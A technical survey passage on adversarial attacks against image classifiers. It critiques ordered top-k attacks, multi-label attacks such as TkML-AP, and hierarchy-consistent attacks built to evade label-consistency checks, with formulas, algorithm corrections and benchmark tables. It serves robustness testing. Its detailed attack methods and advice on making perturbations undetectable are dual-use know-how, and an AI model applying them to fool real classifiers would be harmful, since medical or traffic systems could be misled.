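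Two of the paper's formulas cause problems if implemented literally. The first uses the singular value decomposition $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The linearised requirements have the form $A\delta \leq c$, which becomes $U\Sigma\epsilon \leq c$ in the new coordinates $\epsilon = V^\top\delta$. The paper then multiplies both sides by $U^\top$, but $U^\top$ can have negative entries, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the simplest case, $-\delta \leq -1$ requires a change of at least 1. With $U = -1$, the paper's version requires a change of at most 1, and the smallest solution is no change. Keeping $U$ on the left avoids this error without making the optimisation problem larger. The attack could still make some progress with the error, so one can't tell from its success rates whether the released code contains it.

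The other formula computes the linear approximation at the anchor. With the original image as the anchor, the program would give the same answer at every iteration, so the approximation has to be computed at the current image.

### What the longer lists show

The 2025 tests again use 1,000 images, one per class, and four networks, with the larger DeiT-B in place of DeiT-S. Each k has five random target lists, the same five for every image. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with 60 steps, with norms averaged over successful attacks.

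| k | QuadAttacK success | RisingAttacK success | QuadAttacK $\ell_2$ | RisingAttacK $\ell_2$ | Seconds per image, QuadAttacK | Seconds per image, RisingAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 83.4% | 83.1% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 60.2% | 84.2% | 11.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 20.8% | 66.4% | 11.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 |

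The norms in this table come from the column that the paper labels $\ell_1$, but they are almost certainly $\ell_2$ norms because the paper seems to have swapped the two headings. It lists $\ell_1$ values around 10 and $\ell_2$ values in the thousands, but a perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm can't exceed its $\ell_1$ norm. The 2023 paper lists the larger values under $\ell_1$.

Up to k = 20, RisingAttacK's main advantage on ResNet-50 is its smaller perturbations. At k = 20, the largest change it makes to any pixel value averages about 7/255, compared with 28/255 for QuadAttacK. This average is below the common limit of 8/255, but some successful perturbations may exceed it.

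Beyond k = 20, RisingAttacK also succeeds more often, but at k = 30 it takes five times as long per image as QuadAttacK, which could run about 300 steps in the same time. More steps would probably help QuadAttacK a lot, since going from 30 to 60 steps raised its success from 0.2% to 60% at k = 25 and from zero to 21% at k = 30. RisingAttacK with 30 steps took 7.1 seconds per image at k = 25 and succeeded on only 4% of attempts. If only success at k = 25 or 30 matters and time is short, these results favour QuadAttacK on this network.

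The same attack can also give very different results on the same network architecture. QuadAttacK with 60 steps succeeded on 25% of attempts at k = 20 on ResNet-50 in the 2023 paper, and on 83% in the 2025 paper. The two papers took their trained weights from different software packages, and attack settings may have differed too. A success rate measured on one set of ResNet-50 weights may therefore not hold for another.

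In the 2025 results for ViT-B, with 60 steps at k = 30, RisingAttacK succeeded with all five target lists on 83% of the images. Whether a list is possible doesn't depend on the image, so all five are possible, though perhaps not with the small margin that QuadAttacK adds. QuadAttacK succeeded on only 33% of attempts in this test, so impossible lists can't explain its failures.

The share of images on which at least one list works can be much higher than the average success rate. On ResNet-50 at k = 30, RisingAttacK succeeded with at least one of the five lists on 88% of images and with all five on 39%. An attacker who would accept any of several lists therefore has a much easier task than one who needs a specific list.

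### A score that rewards failure

To combine success and perturbation size in one number, the 2025 paper proposes a figure of merits. With $S$ for the success rate, and R and Q for RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK, it is

$$\mathrm{FoM} = \frac{S_R}{S_Q} \cdot \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\|\delta_Q\|_1}{\|\delta_R\|_1} + \frac{\|\delta_Q\|_2}{\|\delta_R\|_2} + \frac{\|\delta_Q\|_\infty}{\|\delta_R\|_\infty}\right),$$

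where the norms are averages over successful attacks. A score above 1 means that RisingAttacK is better overall. (The swapped headings don't affect the score, because it averages over all three norms.)

On ViT-B at k = 5 with 60 steps, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 99.8%. The ratio of success rates is 0.57, and QuadAttacK's norms are on average 3.1 times as large as RisingAttacK's, so the score is 1.76. RisingAttacK wins by this measure even though it failed far more often.

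The norms are also averaged over successful attacks only, which may favour RisingAttacK if it failed on the harder images. Paniagua and colleagues caution that norms are comparable only when success rates are similar, but their score compares norms even when success rates differ.

The score also becomes meaningless when the other attack almost always fails. On ViT-B at k = 20 with 30 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded on 0.04% of attempts, or two out of 5,000, and the score is 1,611. One more success would have cut the score by about a third.

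The 57% reflects a weakness of the attack rather than a strength of the network. Each shorter target list is the start of a longer one, so an image that returns the right ten labels in order also returns the right first five. RisingAttacK succeeded on 99.4% of attempts at k = 10 on ViT-B, so nearly all the k = 5 lists were achievable. A tester should therefore check that success doesn't rise with k. If it does, the successful images for the longer list also count as successes for the shorter one, although their perturbations may be larger than necessary.

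### When the order matters to an attacker

In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues gave two examples of why an attacker might want to control the order. In the first, a medical program sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment changes the top three answers for a very-high-risk patient to "moderate", "low" and "minimal". The researchers argue that an attack without a fixed order might return "low", "very high" and "minimal", which would look suspicious. In the second, an attacker wants a traffic system to classify personal cars as commercial vehicles first and public transit second. An unordered attack might return "emergency vehicle" and alert the operators.

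The examples show why an attacker might want to choose which labels appear, but neither shows that order matters. The suspicious lists contain "very high" and "emergency vehicle", which aren't among the attacker's target labels, so a successful target-set attack could never produce those lists. In the cancer example, a target-set attack would produce the same three labels in some order, and putting "moderate" first would require only one extra condition.

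The 2025 paper has a better example in recommendation systems, where the first item gets more attention than the tenth. An attacker promoting several products there may well care about more than first place. The paper also argues that controlling the whole list lets an attacker evade detectors that check only whether the top label has changed. That argument is weaker, because an ordered attack on a correctly classified image always changes the top label. Controlling the list might help against a detector that looks for implausible lists, but only if the attacker picks labels that plausibly belong together.

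The experiments mostly use random lists, such as a mask, an analog clock, a slide rule and a Siberian husky, which few readers would find plausible. More plausible lists may be easier to produce. When Zhang and Wu targeted the five labels that ResNet-50 ranked highest after the true one, distillation needed an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.65, compared with 1.47 for the five lowest-ranked labels. Random labels needed 1.35, almost as much as the lowest-ranked ones. The 2025 paper similarly found that the lowest-ranked labels were no harder to target than random ones. Tests with random lists may therefore overstate how large a perturbation a realistic attacker would need.

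A precise order may also be fragile. QuadAttacK requires a gap of only 0.2 between neighbouring logits, so each target gets about 1.2 times the probability of the next. Paniagua and colleagues saw such small gaps in their examples and consider them desirable, because the goal is the order and not the size of the gaps. But a photograph may be compressed or resized before it reaches the classifier. If each of 30 gaps had a 99% chance of surviving this, independently of the others, the whole list would survive only 74% of the time, whereas an attacker who needs only the first label to be right could lose most of the gaps and still succeed.

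The attacker also needs the weights of the network in question, since the 2023 paper reports that QuadAttacK's images don't transfer easily between networks. For most purposes, then, an ordered attack demonstrates how much control an attacker with those weights can have. Where users care only whether the true label is in the list, an attack that excludes it is more dangerous.

### What the NIST guideline supports

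The 2025 paper also cites official guidance to support its claim that "security evaluations now recommend K > 1". Its one example is Special Publication 800-226 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the paper, this guideline devotes an entire discussion to choosing the top k items privately, and this shows that regulators need tests for wrongly ordered lists.

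The guideline is about differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. The usual method adds random noise to the results so that they come out about the same whether or not a given person's data is included. NIST says the guideline should help organisations think more consistently about software vendors' privacy claims. It isn't a manual for testing image classifiers against attackers.

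The draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), doesn't contain the discussion that the paper describes. It has sections on counts, sums, averages, minimum and maximum values, machine learning and synthetic data, but none on selecting the top k items. Its 46 references don't include *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (Durfee and Rogers, 2019), which the paper calls the guideline's main example.

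NIST published the final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in March 2025. Even if that version added such a discussion, the paper's conclusion wouldn't follow. Durfee and Rogers study how to find the most common items in a database without exposing individual users. Their "top k" are the items with the highest counts, and the data's owner adds random noise to protect users. In an ordered attack, an adversary computes the perturbation to make the classifier return a particular wrong list.

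The privacy work does support the more modest point that people use ranked lists and may care about errors below first place. It gives no reason to think that NIST recommends testing classifiers with k above 1, let alone with ordered attacks. Any justification for such tests has to be based on how a particular system uses its list.

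## Testing multi-label classifiers that return k labels

Nearly all the attacks described so far push a single true label down the ranking. A picture of a person walking a dog past a parked car has three true labels, and an attacker who wants an entirely wrong list must remove all three. The first attacks on multi-label classifiers, from 2018, did not take k into account. Hu and colleagues designed the first attacks for multi-label systems that return a fixed number of labels, and also tested how well an attack designed for a list of three labels works against a longer list.

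### What changes when several labels are true

Sigmoid scores, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to 1, so an attack can lower one without raising another. If an attack halved every score, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would return nothing, but a system that returns the top three labels would return the same three. To remove every true label from the top k, an attack must rank at least k wrong labels above all the true ones.

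Those wrong labels have to outscore the highest-scoring true label, which can change during the attack. If the true labels "person" and "dog" score 0.9 and 0.7, lowering "person" to 0.5 makes "dog" the highest-scoring true label.

The number of wrong labels available also affects how hard the attack is. Hu and colleagues count an average of 1.43 true labels per image in PASCAL VOC, which has 20 labels, and 3.67 in MS COCO, which has 80. To push every true label out of the top 10, the attacker has to raise ten wrong labels above them, out of about 19 on VOC and about 76 on COCO.

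A threshold also allows many more possible outputs than a fixed k. A classifier that applies a threshold to its scores for $m$ labels can return any of $2^m$ label sets, which is about a million for VOC and $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ for COCO. Fixing k at 3 reduces these numbers to 1,140 and 82,160.

Each label has its own sigmoid, but all the scores come from the same network, so a pixel change that affects one label usually affects others. Some labels are also much easier to add than others. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel attacked each COCO label separately with a fixed budget. Absent labels with higher initial scores were easier to switch on, with a correlation of 0.76 for one classifier and 0.72 for another. Absent labels also tended to score higher if they were common in the training data. On another dataset, NUS-WIDE, one of the two classifiers gave all absent labels very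 low scores and showed no link between score and ease of attack.

### The first multi-label attacks

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019), first presented at a conference in 2018, introduced the earliest attacks. The attacker names some labels to change and some to keep. Two of the four methods, ML-CW and ML-DeepFool, are designed to get every named label onto the side of its threshold that the attacker wants. The other two, Rank I and Rank II, are designed to get the labels into the order the attacker wants.

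ML-CW adds a penalty for each label whose score is on the wrong side of its threshold. ML-DeepFool treats the thresholds as flat boundaries and solves a set of linear equations for the step that reaches all of them. This forces unnecessary changes, because the attack only requires each score to be on the correct side of its threshold. For example, if a label that should stay has a score of 0.99, the equations move it to exactly 0.5.

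In one test on VOC 2012, the attacker wanted to remove one true label, add one false label and keep the other 18 unchanged. ML-CW changed 98% of the chosen labels. ML-DeepFool changed 12.5%, with a perturbation four times as large.

Threshold and ranking results differed widely in a harder test, where the attacks tried to reverse all 20 labels. ML-CW moved 95% of the labels across the threshold, while Rank I moved only 10%. But Rank I ranked the false label above the true one in 99.3% of pairs, with a perturbation less than a third as large as ML-CW's. It would therefore have ruined almost any top-k list, which an evaluation based only on thresholds would have missed.

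In 2020 Zhou and colleagues introduced MLA-LP, an attack that replaces ML-DeepFool's equations with a linear program, which handles inequalities directly. Van Thiel reports that MLA-LP makes smaller perturbations but doesn't change many labels. In his example, the goal was to change as many of the 80 labels as possible for a COCO picture of a person and a fire hydrant. MLA-LP changed 12, ML-DeepFool 8 and ML-CW 78, though ML-CW left visible traces in the picture.

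### A loss for clearing the list

Hu and colleagues' attack, TkML-AP, starts from the condition for a list without true labels. Let $f_j$ be the score of label $j$ for the altered image, between 0 and 1, and let $f_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest score. Ties aside, no true label is in the top k if

$$\max_{y \in Y} f_y \le f_{[k+1]}.$$

The best true label is then in place k + 1 or lower, and the other true labels are below it. An obvious penalty is the amount by which an image misses this condition,

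$$\left[\max_{y \in Y} f_y - f_{[k+1]}\right]_+,$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. But this penalty involves only two labels at a time, and the label in place k + 1 can change from one step to the next. Hu and colleagues therefore replace it with an average over many labels, which they can compute without sorting the scores.

The replacement relies on a fact about sums. For any numbers $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the sum of the $n$ largest is

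$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_{[i]} = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ n\lambda + \sum_{j=1}^{m} [t_j - \lambda]_+ \right\}.$$

To see why, we can subtract $\lambda$ from each of the $n$ largest numbers and add $n\lambda$ back, which leaves their sum unchanged. The expression in braces differs only in that it counts negative differences as zero and includes any positive differences from the remaining numbers. Neither change can make it smaller. If $\lambda$ equals the $n$-th largest number, neither has any effect, so the two sides are equal.

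Now let $t_j = [\max_{y \in Y} f_y - f_j]_+$ be the gap between the best true label and label $j$. The penalty above is the $(m-k)$-th largest gap, so the average of the $m-k$ largest gaps can't be smaller than the penalty. Writing that average with $\lambda$ and adding a term for the size of the perturbation gives the loss for exclusion:

$$\min_{\lambda,\,\delta}\; \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda + \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\max_{y \in Y} f_y - f_j - \lambda\right]_+.$$

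The constant $\beta$ sets how much the size of the perturbation counts. The attack updates $\delta$ and $\lambda$ together by gradient descent.

### The loss on five labels

Suppose a classifier scores five labels and returns two, and the correct labels for an image are "person" and "dog". The table gives made-up scores before and after a successful attack.

| Label | True? | Score before | Gap before | Score after | Gap after |
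|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Dog | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Car | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Chair | No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cat | No | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Before the attack, the highest true-label score is 0.90 and the third-highest score overall is 0.60, so the penalty is 0.30. The three largest gaps are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and their average is about 0.57. The formula with $\lambda$ gives the same result. At $\lambda = 0.3$, "cat" adds 0.5 to the sum and "chair" adds 0.3, for a total of 0.8, and 0.3 + 0.8/3 is about 0.57.

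After the attack, "car" and "chair" fill the list and the penalty is zero, but the average gap is still 0.13 because "cat" and "dog" remain below "person". The loss therefore doesn't indicate when the attack has succeeded, so the algorithm has to check the list after each step.

In the example, the loss before the attack equals the score of "person" minus the average of the three lowest scores. This closely resembles the relative cross-entropy of Zhang and colleagues, which compares the true logit with the average logit. A gradient step lowers the score of "person" and gives equal weight to raising the scores of "car", "chair" and "cat", although any two would be enough to fill the list.

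The sum also includes the true labels. If "cat" were a third true label with a score of 0.10, the same step would still push that score up. The original condition has a related problem when a picture has more than k true labels, because the label in place k + 1 may be a true one. With k = 2 and three true labels tied at 0.8, the condition holds even if every wrong label scores far lower. Comparing the best true label with the k-th highest wrong label would avoid this.

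### A loss for planting chosen labels

For a target-set attack, let $A$ be the k wrong labels that should fill the list. Hu and colleagues compare the sum of the k highest scores with the sum of the target scores:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{[i]} - \sum_{j \in A} f_j.$$

The difference is zero if the target labels have the k highest scores and positive otherwise. The same fact about sums turns it into

$$\min_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_{j \in A}[\lambda - f_j]_+ + \sum_{j \notin A}[f_j - \lambda]_+\right\}.$$

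Here $\lambda$ works like a movable threshold. Target labels below it and other labels above it add to the loss. In the example, with "chair" and "cat" as targets, the two highest scores add up to 1.6 and the target scores to 0.4, so the loss is 1.2. A threshold of 0.65 gives the same total, with 0.35 from "chair", 0.55 from "cat", 0.25 from "person" and 0.05 from "dog". Unlike the exclusion loss, this loss is exact and reaches zero only when every target scores at least as high as every other label.

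Hu and colleagues adapted Rank I as a baseline. The adapted version penalises the highest non-target score minus the lowest target score, which is 0.9 − 0.1 in the example. Each step therefore changes only the scores for "person" and "cat", whereas the sum-based loss changes the scores for all four misplaced labels at once. This difference should matter more for longer lists, which usually have more misplaced labels.

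### Clearing the list nearly always works

Hu and colleagues tested the attacks with full access to two networks, an Inception v3 for VOC 2012 and a ResNet-50 for COCO 2014. Both were originally single-label networks, so the researchers replaced the softmax with sigmoids and retrained them. From each dataset, they took 1,000 validation images for which the list of k labels was correct before the attack, meaning it contained all the true labels or only true labels.

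At k = 3, exclusion succeeded on 99.6% of the VOC images and 100% of the COCO images. The baseline, an adapted kFool, succeeded on 93.7% of the VOC images and 61.4% of the COCO images, and its average perturbations were 3 times as large on VOC and 11 times as large on COCO.

Hu and colleagues adapted kFool only roughly. kFool pushes one true label below k rivals, and they replaced that label's score with the highest score among all the true labels. They mention no change to the choice of rivals, which in kFool are the k highest-ranked other classes. If those can include true labels, one step may push "person" down by raising "dog", and the next may do the reverse. This would explain why the baseline did much worse on COCO, where images have more true labels.

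Hu and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to explicitly taking the top-k ranking into account, but kFool does that too. Su and colleagues later found that ordinary PGD, which ignores k, succeeded on 90% of COCO images at k = 3, compared with 61% for the adapted kFool, though PGD's perturbations were about 30% larger. The COCO result is therefore stronger evidence that the baseline was weak than that a top-k loss is needed.

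### Chosen labels are harder to plant

Hu and colleagues used easy, random and hard target sets. The easy set contains the k wrong labels with the highest scores, and the hard set contains the k wrong labels with the lowest. The table shows the success rates.

| Targets | k | Adapted Rank I, VOC | TkML-AP, VOC | Adapted Rank I, COCO | TkML-AP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
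| Easy | 10 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Random | 3 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Random | 10 | 67.7% | 76.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 3 | 68.0% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Hard | 10 | 39.1% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 73.1% |

With easy targets, the two losses do almost equally well. The sum-based loss has its largest advantage with hard targets at k = 10, as expected if it helps correct many misplaced labels at once. On VOC, these targets are the ten lowest-ranked wrong labels, which make up half of all the classes, so the attack has to swap the bottom half of the ranking with the top half.

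The attack can produce many of the lists it failed to produce here if it is allowed a larger perturbation. In these tests, the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation could not exceed 2, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, whereas the exclusion attack had a limit of 10. For hard targets at k = 10, lowering the target-set attack's limit to 1 reduced success to 10% on VOC and 24% on COCO, and raising it to 10 increased success to 95% and 96%. Quoting the 57% without the limit would make the network look far more robust than it is.

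Using scores instead of logits may also hinder attacks on hard targets. The sigmoid is nearly flat for very low scores, so the gradient for a very unlikely target is weak at the start. If two labels have scores of 0.5 and 0.001, the same small increase in logit raises the first score about 250 times as much as the second.

Many failed attempts still seem to come close. Su and colleagues reran the attack with 300 steps and also measured what share of the target labels appeared in the list. For hard targets at k = 10 on VOC, the attack succeeded completely on 36% of the images, but the list contained 77% of the target labels on average.

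### An attack on three labels rarely works on five

An attacker may not know how many labels a system returns. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the images they had computed for k = 3 on lists of five and ten labels. The table compares these results with those of attacks computed for k = 5 and k = 10.

| Length of the list | VOC, attack for k = 3 | VOC, attack for this length | COCO, attack for k = 3 | COCO, attack for this length |
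|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 99.3% | 26.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 98.3% | 3.9% | 100% |

On VOC, TkML-AP perturbations made for k = 3 almost always fooled a classifier that returned three labels, but almost never one that returned five. Like kFool, TkML-AP stops as soon as it succeeds, usually with the true labels just below third place. Larger perturbations alone don't make the attack work on longer lists. The adapted kFool's perturbations for k = 3 were three times as large as TkML-AP's on VOC, but they succeeded on only 16% of images for a list of five and 3% for a list of ten.

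Returning ten labels gives a system little protection against an attack that aims at ten labels from the start. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of the VOC images and every COCO image. Its perturbations were on average only 24% larger than for three labels on VOC, and 20% larger on COCO.

An attacker who doesn't know k can therefore assume a large value, which takes a little more effort but also covers shorter lists. Similarly, when a service lets customers choose how many labels to receive, a tester should use the longest list available.

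### What the success rates count

The 26.5% on COCO also makes it unclear what the 100% at k = 3 means. The consistency score only requires that the list omit at least one true label and include at least one incorrect label. In the published algorithm, the attack stops as soon as the list meets this condition, so the list may still contain true labels.

If the attack instead removed every true label from the top three on every COCO picture, the top five would contain at most two true labels. Any picture with three or more true labels would then also count as a success for a list of five. But the success rate for five was 26.5%, so no more than 26.5% of the pictures could have had three or more true labels. Those pictures would need to average more than eight true labels to bring the overall average up to COCO's 3.67.

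Unless the test pictures were very unusual, either the attack often left true labels in the top three, or Hu and colleagues counted successes more strictly than their formula does. The rerun by Su and colleagues makes the stricter count more likely. At k = 3 on COCO, the attack scored 99.9% on their graded measure, which falls whenever a true label stays in the list, with perturbations of about the same size as in the original tests. If Hu and colleagues did use the stricter count, the 100% is a stronger result than the printed formula implies, and the 26.5% is the share of pictures on which every true label also left the top five.

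### One perturbation for all pictures

Hu and colleagues computed universal perturbations with much the same loop as Tursynbek and colleagues, but used TkML-AP in place of kFool. They computed each perturbation on 3,000 COCO images and tested it on 1,000 others. Their baseline used a similar loop with the adapted kFool.

| k | Universal TkML-AP | Universal kFool | Size, TkML-AP | Size, kFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
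| 1 | 86.5% | 63.9% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 82.0% | 74.6% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 80.5% | 73.2% | 0.16 | 0.51 |

Both methods can reach higher success rates than these, because both loops stopped once the pattern worked on 70% of the training images. With a much looser limit on the norm, the kFool pattern for k = 1 succeeded on 97.6% of the test images, but it was more than nine times as large as the TkML-AP pattern. The main advantage of TkML-AP here is its much smaller pattern.

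Returning more labels reduces the success of universal perturbations more on VOC than on COCO. In tests by Su and colleagues, the success rate of universal TkML-AP fell from 64% at k = 3 to 42% at k = 10 on VOC, but only from 78% to 74% on COCO. At k = 10, a single perturbation has to raise ten wrong labels on nearly every picture, and VOC has few labels to choose from.

### Giving up on the hardest label

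Fengguang Su, Ou Wu and Weiyao Zhu of Tianjin University, who made this comparison, also proposed their own attack. *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* accepted their paper in May 2024. They start from the premise that some true labels are much harder to remove than others, and that an attack can waste effort on the harder ones.

In one example, the true labels are "person", "motorbike" and "boat". An earlier attack that gave all three equal weight lowered their scores to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, so only "boat" fell below 0.5. When Su and colleagues reduced the weight of "person" to a tenth, the scores became 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37. "Person" scored higher than it did under equal weights, but both other labels fell below 0.5.

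Their method gives every true label its own condition instead of comparing only the best one with place k + 1. For true label $j$, the condition is

$$f_j \le f_{[k+1]} + \zeta_j,$$

where the slack $\zeta_j$ measures how far the label is from leaving the list. A second set of conditions does the same for a threshold of 0.5. The attack minimises the squared slacks, each multiplied by a weight of $\min(1, \epsilon/\zeta_j)$, so a label with a large slack counts for less. It raises $\epsilon$ by 1% after each step that lowers the overall loss, which gradually brings the difficult labels back in, and reduces $\epsilon$ if the loss rises.

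The gains over TkML-AP are mostly small. For exclusion at k = 10, the success rate rose from 87.9% to 91.4% on VOC and from 94.7% to 99.5% on Open Images, which has 9,605 classes. For hard target sets at k = 10 on VOC, it rose only from 36.4% to 37.5%. The method suits an attacker who wants to remove as many true labels as possible. Skipping "person" doesn't help an attacker who needs to remove all of them, unless the attack removes that label later.

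### Attacks without access to the weights

TkML-AP needs the network's gradients. Reza and colleagues tested their score-based attack, GSBA$^K$, on the Inception v3 network that Hu and colleagues had trained for VOC. They used 100 images with exactly k true labels each and counted a success only if the target labels filled the list. (Their formal description assumes that the scores add up to 1, which is not true of sigmoid scores, but the attack only uses differences between scores.)

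With k = 2 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 4, the success rates depended heavily on the number of queries:

| Targets | GSBA$^K$, 10,000 queries | GSBA$^K$, 40,000 queries | Adapted Square Attack, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 83% | 66% |
| Random | 9% | 53% | 15% |
| Hard | 5% | 53% | 3% |

Square Attack is an earlier score-based method that randomly changes small blocks of the image, and Reza and colleagues adapted its loss to k labels. Its 3% success rate for hard targets would have suggested that the classifier was fairly safe, but GSBA$^K$ reached 53% with the same number of queries and the same perturbation limit. These tests stop at k = 2, so they don't show how much harder the attack becomes for multi-label lists of five or ten.

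*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) tests how well nine attacks, including MLA-LP, can make a threshold-based classifier report as many labels as possible. Some attacks could make the classifier report every label, for certain models and datasets. A classifier with a fixed k can't fail this way, since it always returns k labels.

*MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, November 2026) presents an attack that uses only the labels a classifier returns, without scores. It aims to hide one label and leave the others unchanged. It first finds the object with a separate detector and blurs that part of the picture. If the label disappears, the attack reduces the change step by step, checking with each query that the returned labels are still the desired ones. The attacker's goal is a complete list of labels that should be on or off. This doesn't carry over directly to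 a classifier that returns a fixed number k of labels, because hiding one label always brings in another. Chen and colleagues mention only one top-k attack, TkML-AP (2021), in their review of earlier multi-label attacks.

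## Testing attacks on chosen labels that leave the others alone

An attacker who wants software to miss a bicycle usually has no reason to change its labels for the people and cars nearby, and doing so could reveal the attack. Hassan Mahmood and Ehsan Elhamifar of Northeastern University have studied how to leave other labels unchanged when attacking classifiers that use a threshold to turn each label on or off.

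### Why a label rarely changes alone

In the bicycle example from *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, the picture also shows a person, and the attack targets "bicycle" and ignores every other label. The classifier keeps predicting "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" until the perturbation limit reaches 0.2, but it stops predicting "person" once the limit exceeds 0.125. No value of the limit therefore removes all the vehicle labels and keeps "person". A small perturbation that removes only "bicycle" leaves labels for a vehicle of no particular kind.

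Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that attacks change labels unrelated in meaning to the target because of correlations the classifier has learned. For example, a classifier trained on many photographs of cyclists may use some of the same features for "bicycle" and "person", even though "bicycle" does not imply "person" the way it implies "vehicle".

Adding a second term to the loss can penalise changes to the other labels, but it also keeps "vehicle" among the predicted labels, which makes the contradiction more likely. The two terms also tend to push the pixels in nearly opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

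### A bicycle, a boat and a person

The following made-up example uses a small part of the hierarchy for PASCAL VOC. "Vehicle" has the children "wheeled vehicle" and "craft". "Bicycle" is a kind of wheeled vehicle, "boat" is a kind of craft, and "person" is a kind of organism. A consistency check applies two rules:

- If a label is on, its parent must be on.
- If a parent is on, at least one of its children must be on.

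A photograph shows a person pushing a bicycle past a boat, and the attacker wants to hide the bicycle.

| Label | Before | Attack on "bicycle" only | Same attack, other labels held fixed | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Wheeled vehicle | On | Off | On | Off |
| Vehicle | On | On | On | On |
| Craft | On | On | On | On |
| Boat | On | On | On | On |
| Person | On | Off | On | On |
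| Organism | On | On | On | On |
| Result of the check | Passes | Caught at "organism" | Caught at "wheeled vehicle" | Passes |

The attack on "bicycle" alone also happens to turn off "wheeled vehicle", but it turns off "person" too and leaves "organism" on without a label for any specific organism. Holding the other labels fixed keeps "person" on, but it also keeps "wheeled vehicle" on without a label for any specific wheeled vehicle. The consistent attack turns off "bicycle" and "wheeled vehicle" and leaves "vehicle" on because the image also contains a boat. This output would be correct for an image of a person next to a boat, so no rule about labels can detect the attack.

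The paper's definition of consistency covers only the second rule. It requires a parent that is on to have at least one child that is on, and a parent whose children are all off to be off, but these two conditions are logically equivalent. The paper's examples also rely on the first rule, which is broken when "car" stays on without "vehicle", so a tester should program both rules.

### Extending the target set

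The attack therefore first identifies which other labels must change. From each target it moves down the hierarchy and marks every child that is on, unless the child has another parent that is on. It then moves up and marks every parent, unless the parent has another child that is on. In the example it should mark "wheeled vehicle" and stop at "vehicle".

The printed algorithm doesn't always do this. It marks a parent if fewer than two of its unmarked children are on. This gives the right answer for "wheeled vehicle", because the algorithm never marks the target and so still counts "bicycle". At "vehicle", however, "wheeled vehicle" is already marked, so the algorithm counts only "craft" and marks "vehicle" although the boat is still there. To fix this, a programmer can mark the targets at the start and mark a parent only if no unmarked child is on.

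Mahmood and Elhamifar built the hierarchies for PASCAL VOC and NUS-WIDE from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. These hierarchies added broader classes such as "vehicle" to the original labels, bringing the totals to 35 labels for PASCAL VOC and 116 for NUS-WIDE. For OpenImages they used the official hierarchy, which covers 600 of about 9,600 labels.

### What the check catches

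*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022), an earlier version of the work, measured how often a consistency check detects each kind of attack. The attacks targeted one label per picture and could change each pixel value by about one step out of 255. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the check detected for ML-GCN, a classifier that explicitly learns relations between labels. The local check covers only labels related to the target, and the global check covers the whole hierarchy.

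| Attack | VOC, local | VOC, global | NUS-WIDE, local | NUS-WIDE, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 37% | 72% | 44% | 95% |
| Target only, others held fixed | 95% | 95% | 84% | 84% |
| Extended set | 4% | 45% | 19% | 84% |
| Extended set, others held fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four attacks hid the target on at least 97% of the pictures, so measuring only the target would have shown almost no difference between them. On VOC, adding a penalty for changing the other labels made the simple attack easier to detect, because the penalty kept the target's parent labels on. The same penalty made the attack on the extended set undetectable.

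These rates cover only attacked pictures. Judging the check as a defence also requires its false-alarm rate on unattacked pictures. For example, an ordinary photograph of a tractor could break the second rule if the classifier recognises a vehicle but has no label for tractors.

### Keeping the other labels still

The penalty works on small hierarchies but fails when an attacker wants to change several labels out of thousands. In 2024 Mahmood and Elhamifar replaced it with a constraint meant only to keep the total loss on the other labels the same, rather than to make the classifier more confident about them.

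Let $g$ be the gradient of that total loss with respect to the pixels. A small step $e$ leaves the loss roughly unchanged if $g^\top e = 0$, meaning that the step is perpendicular to $g$. The attack takes the sign of the target loss's gradient, as FGSM does, and removes the part that points along $g$:

$$e \propto \nu - \frac{g^\top \nu}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{sign}(g_{\mathrm{target}}).$$

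It then rescales the result so that its largest entry equals the permitted change.

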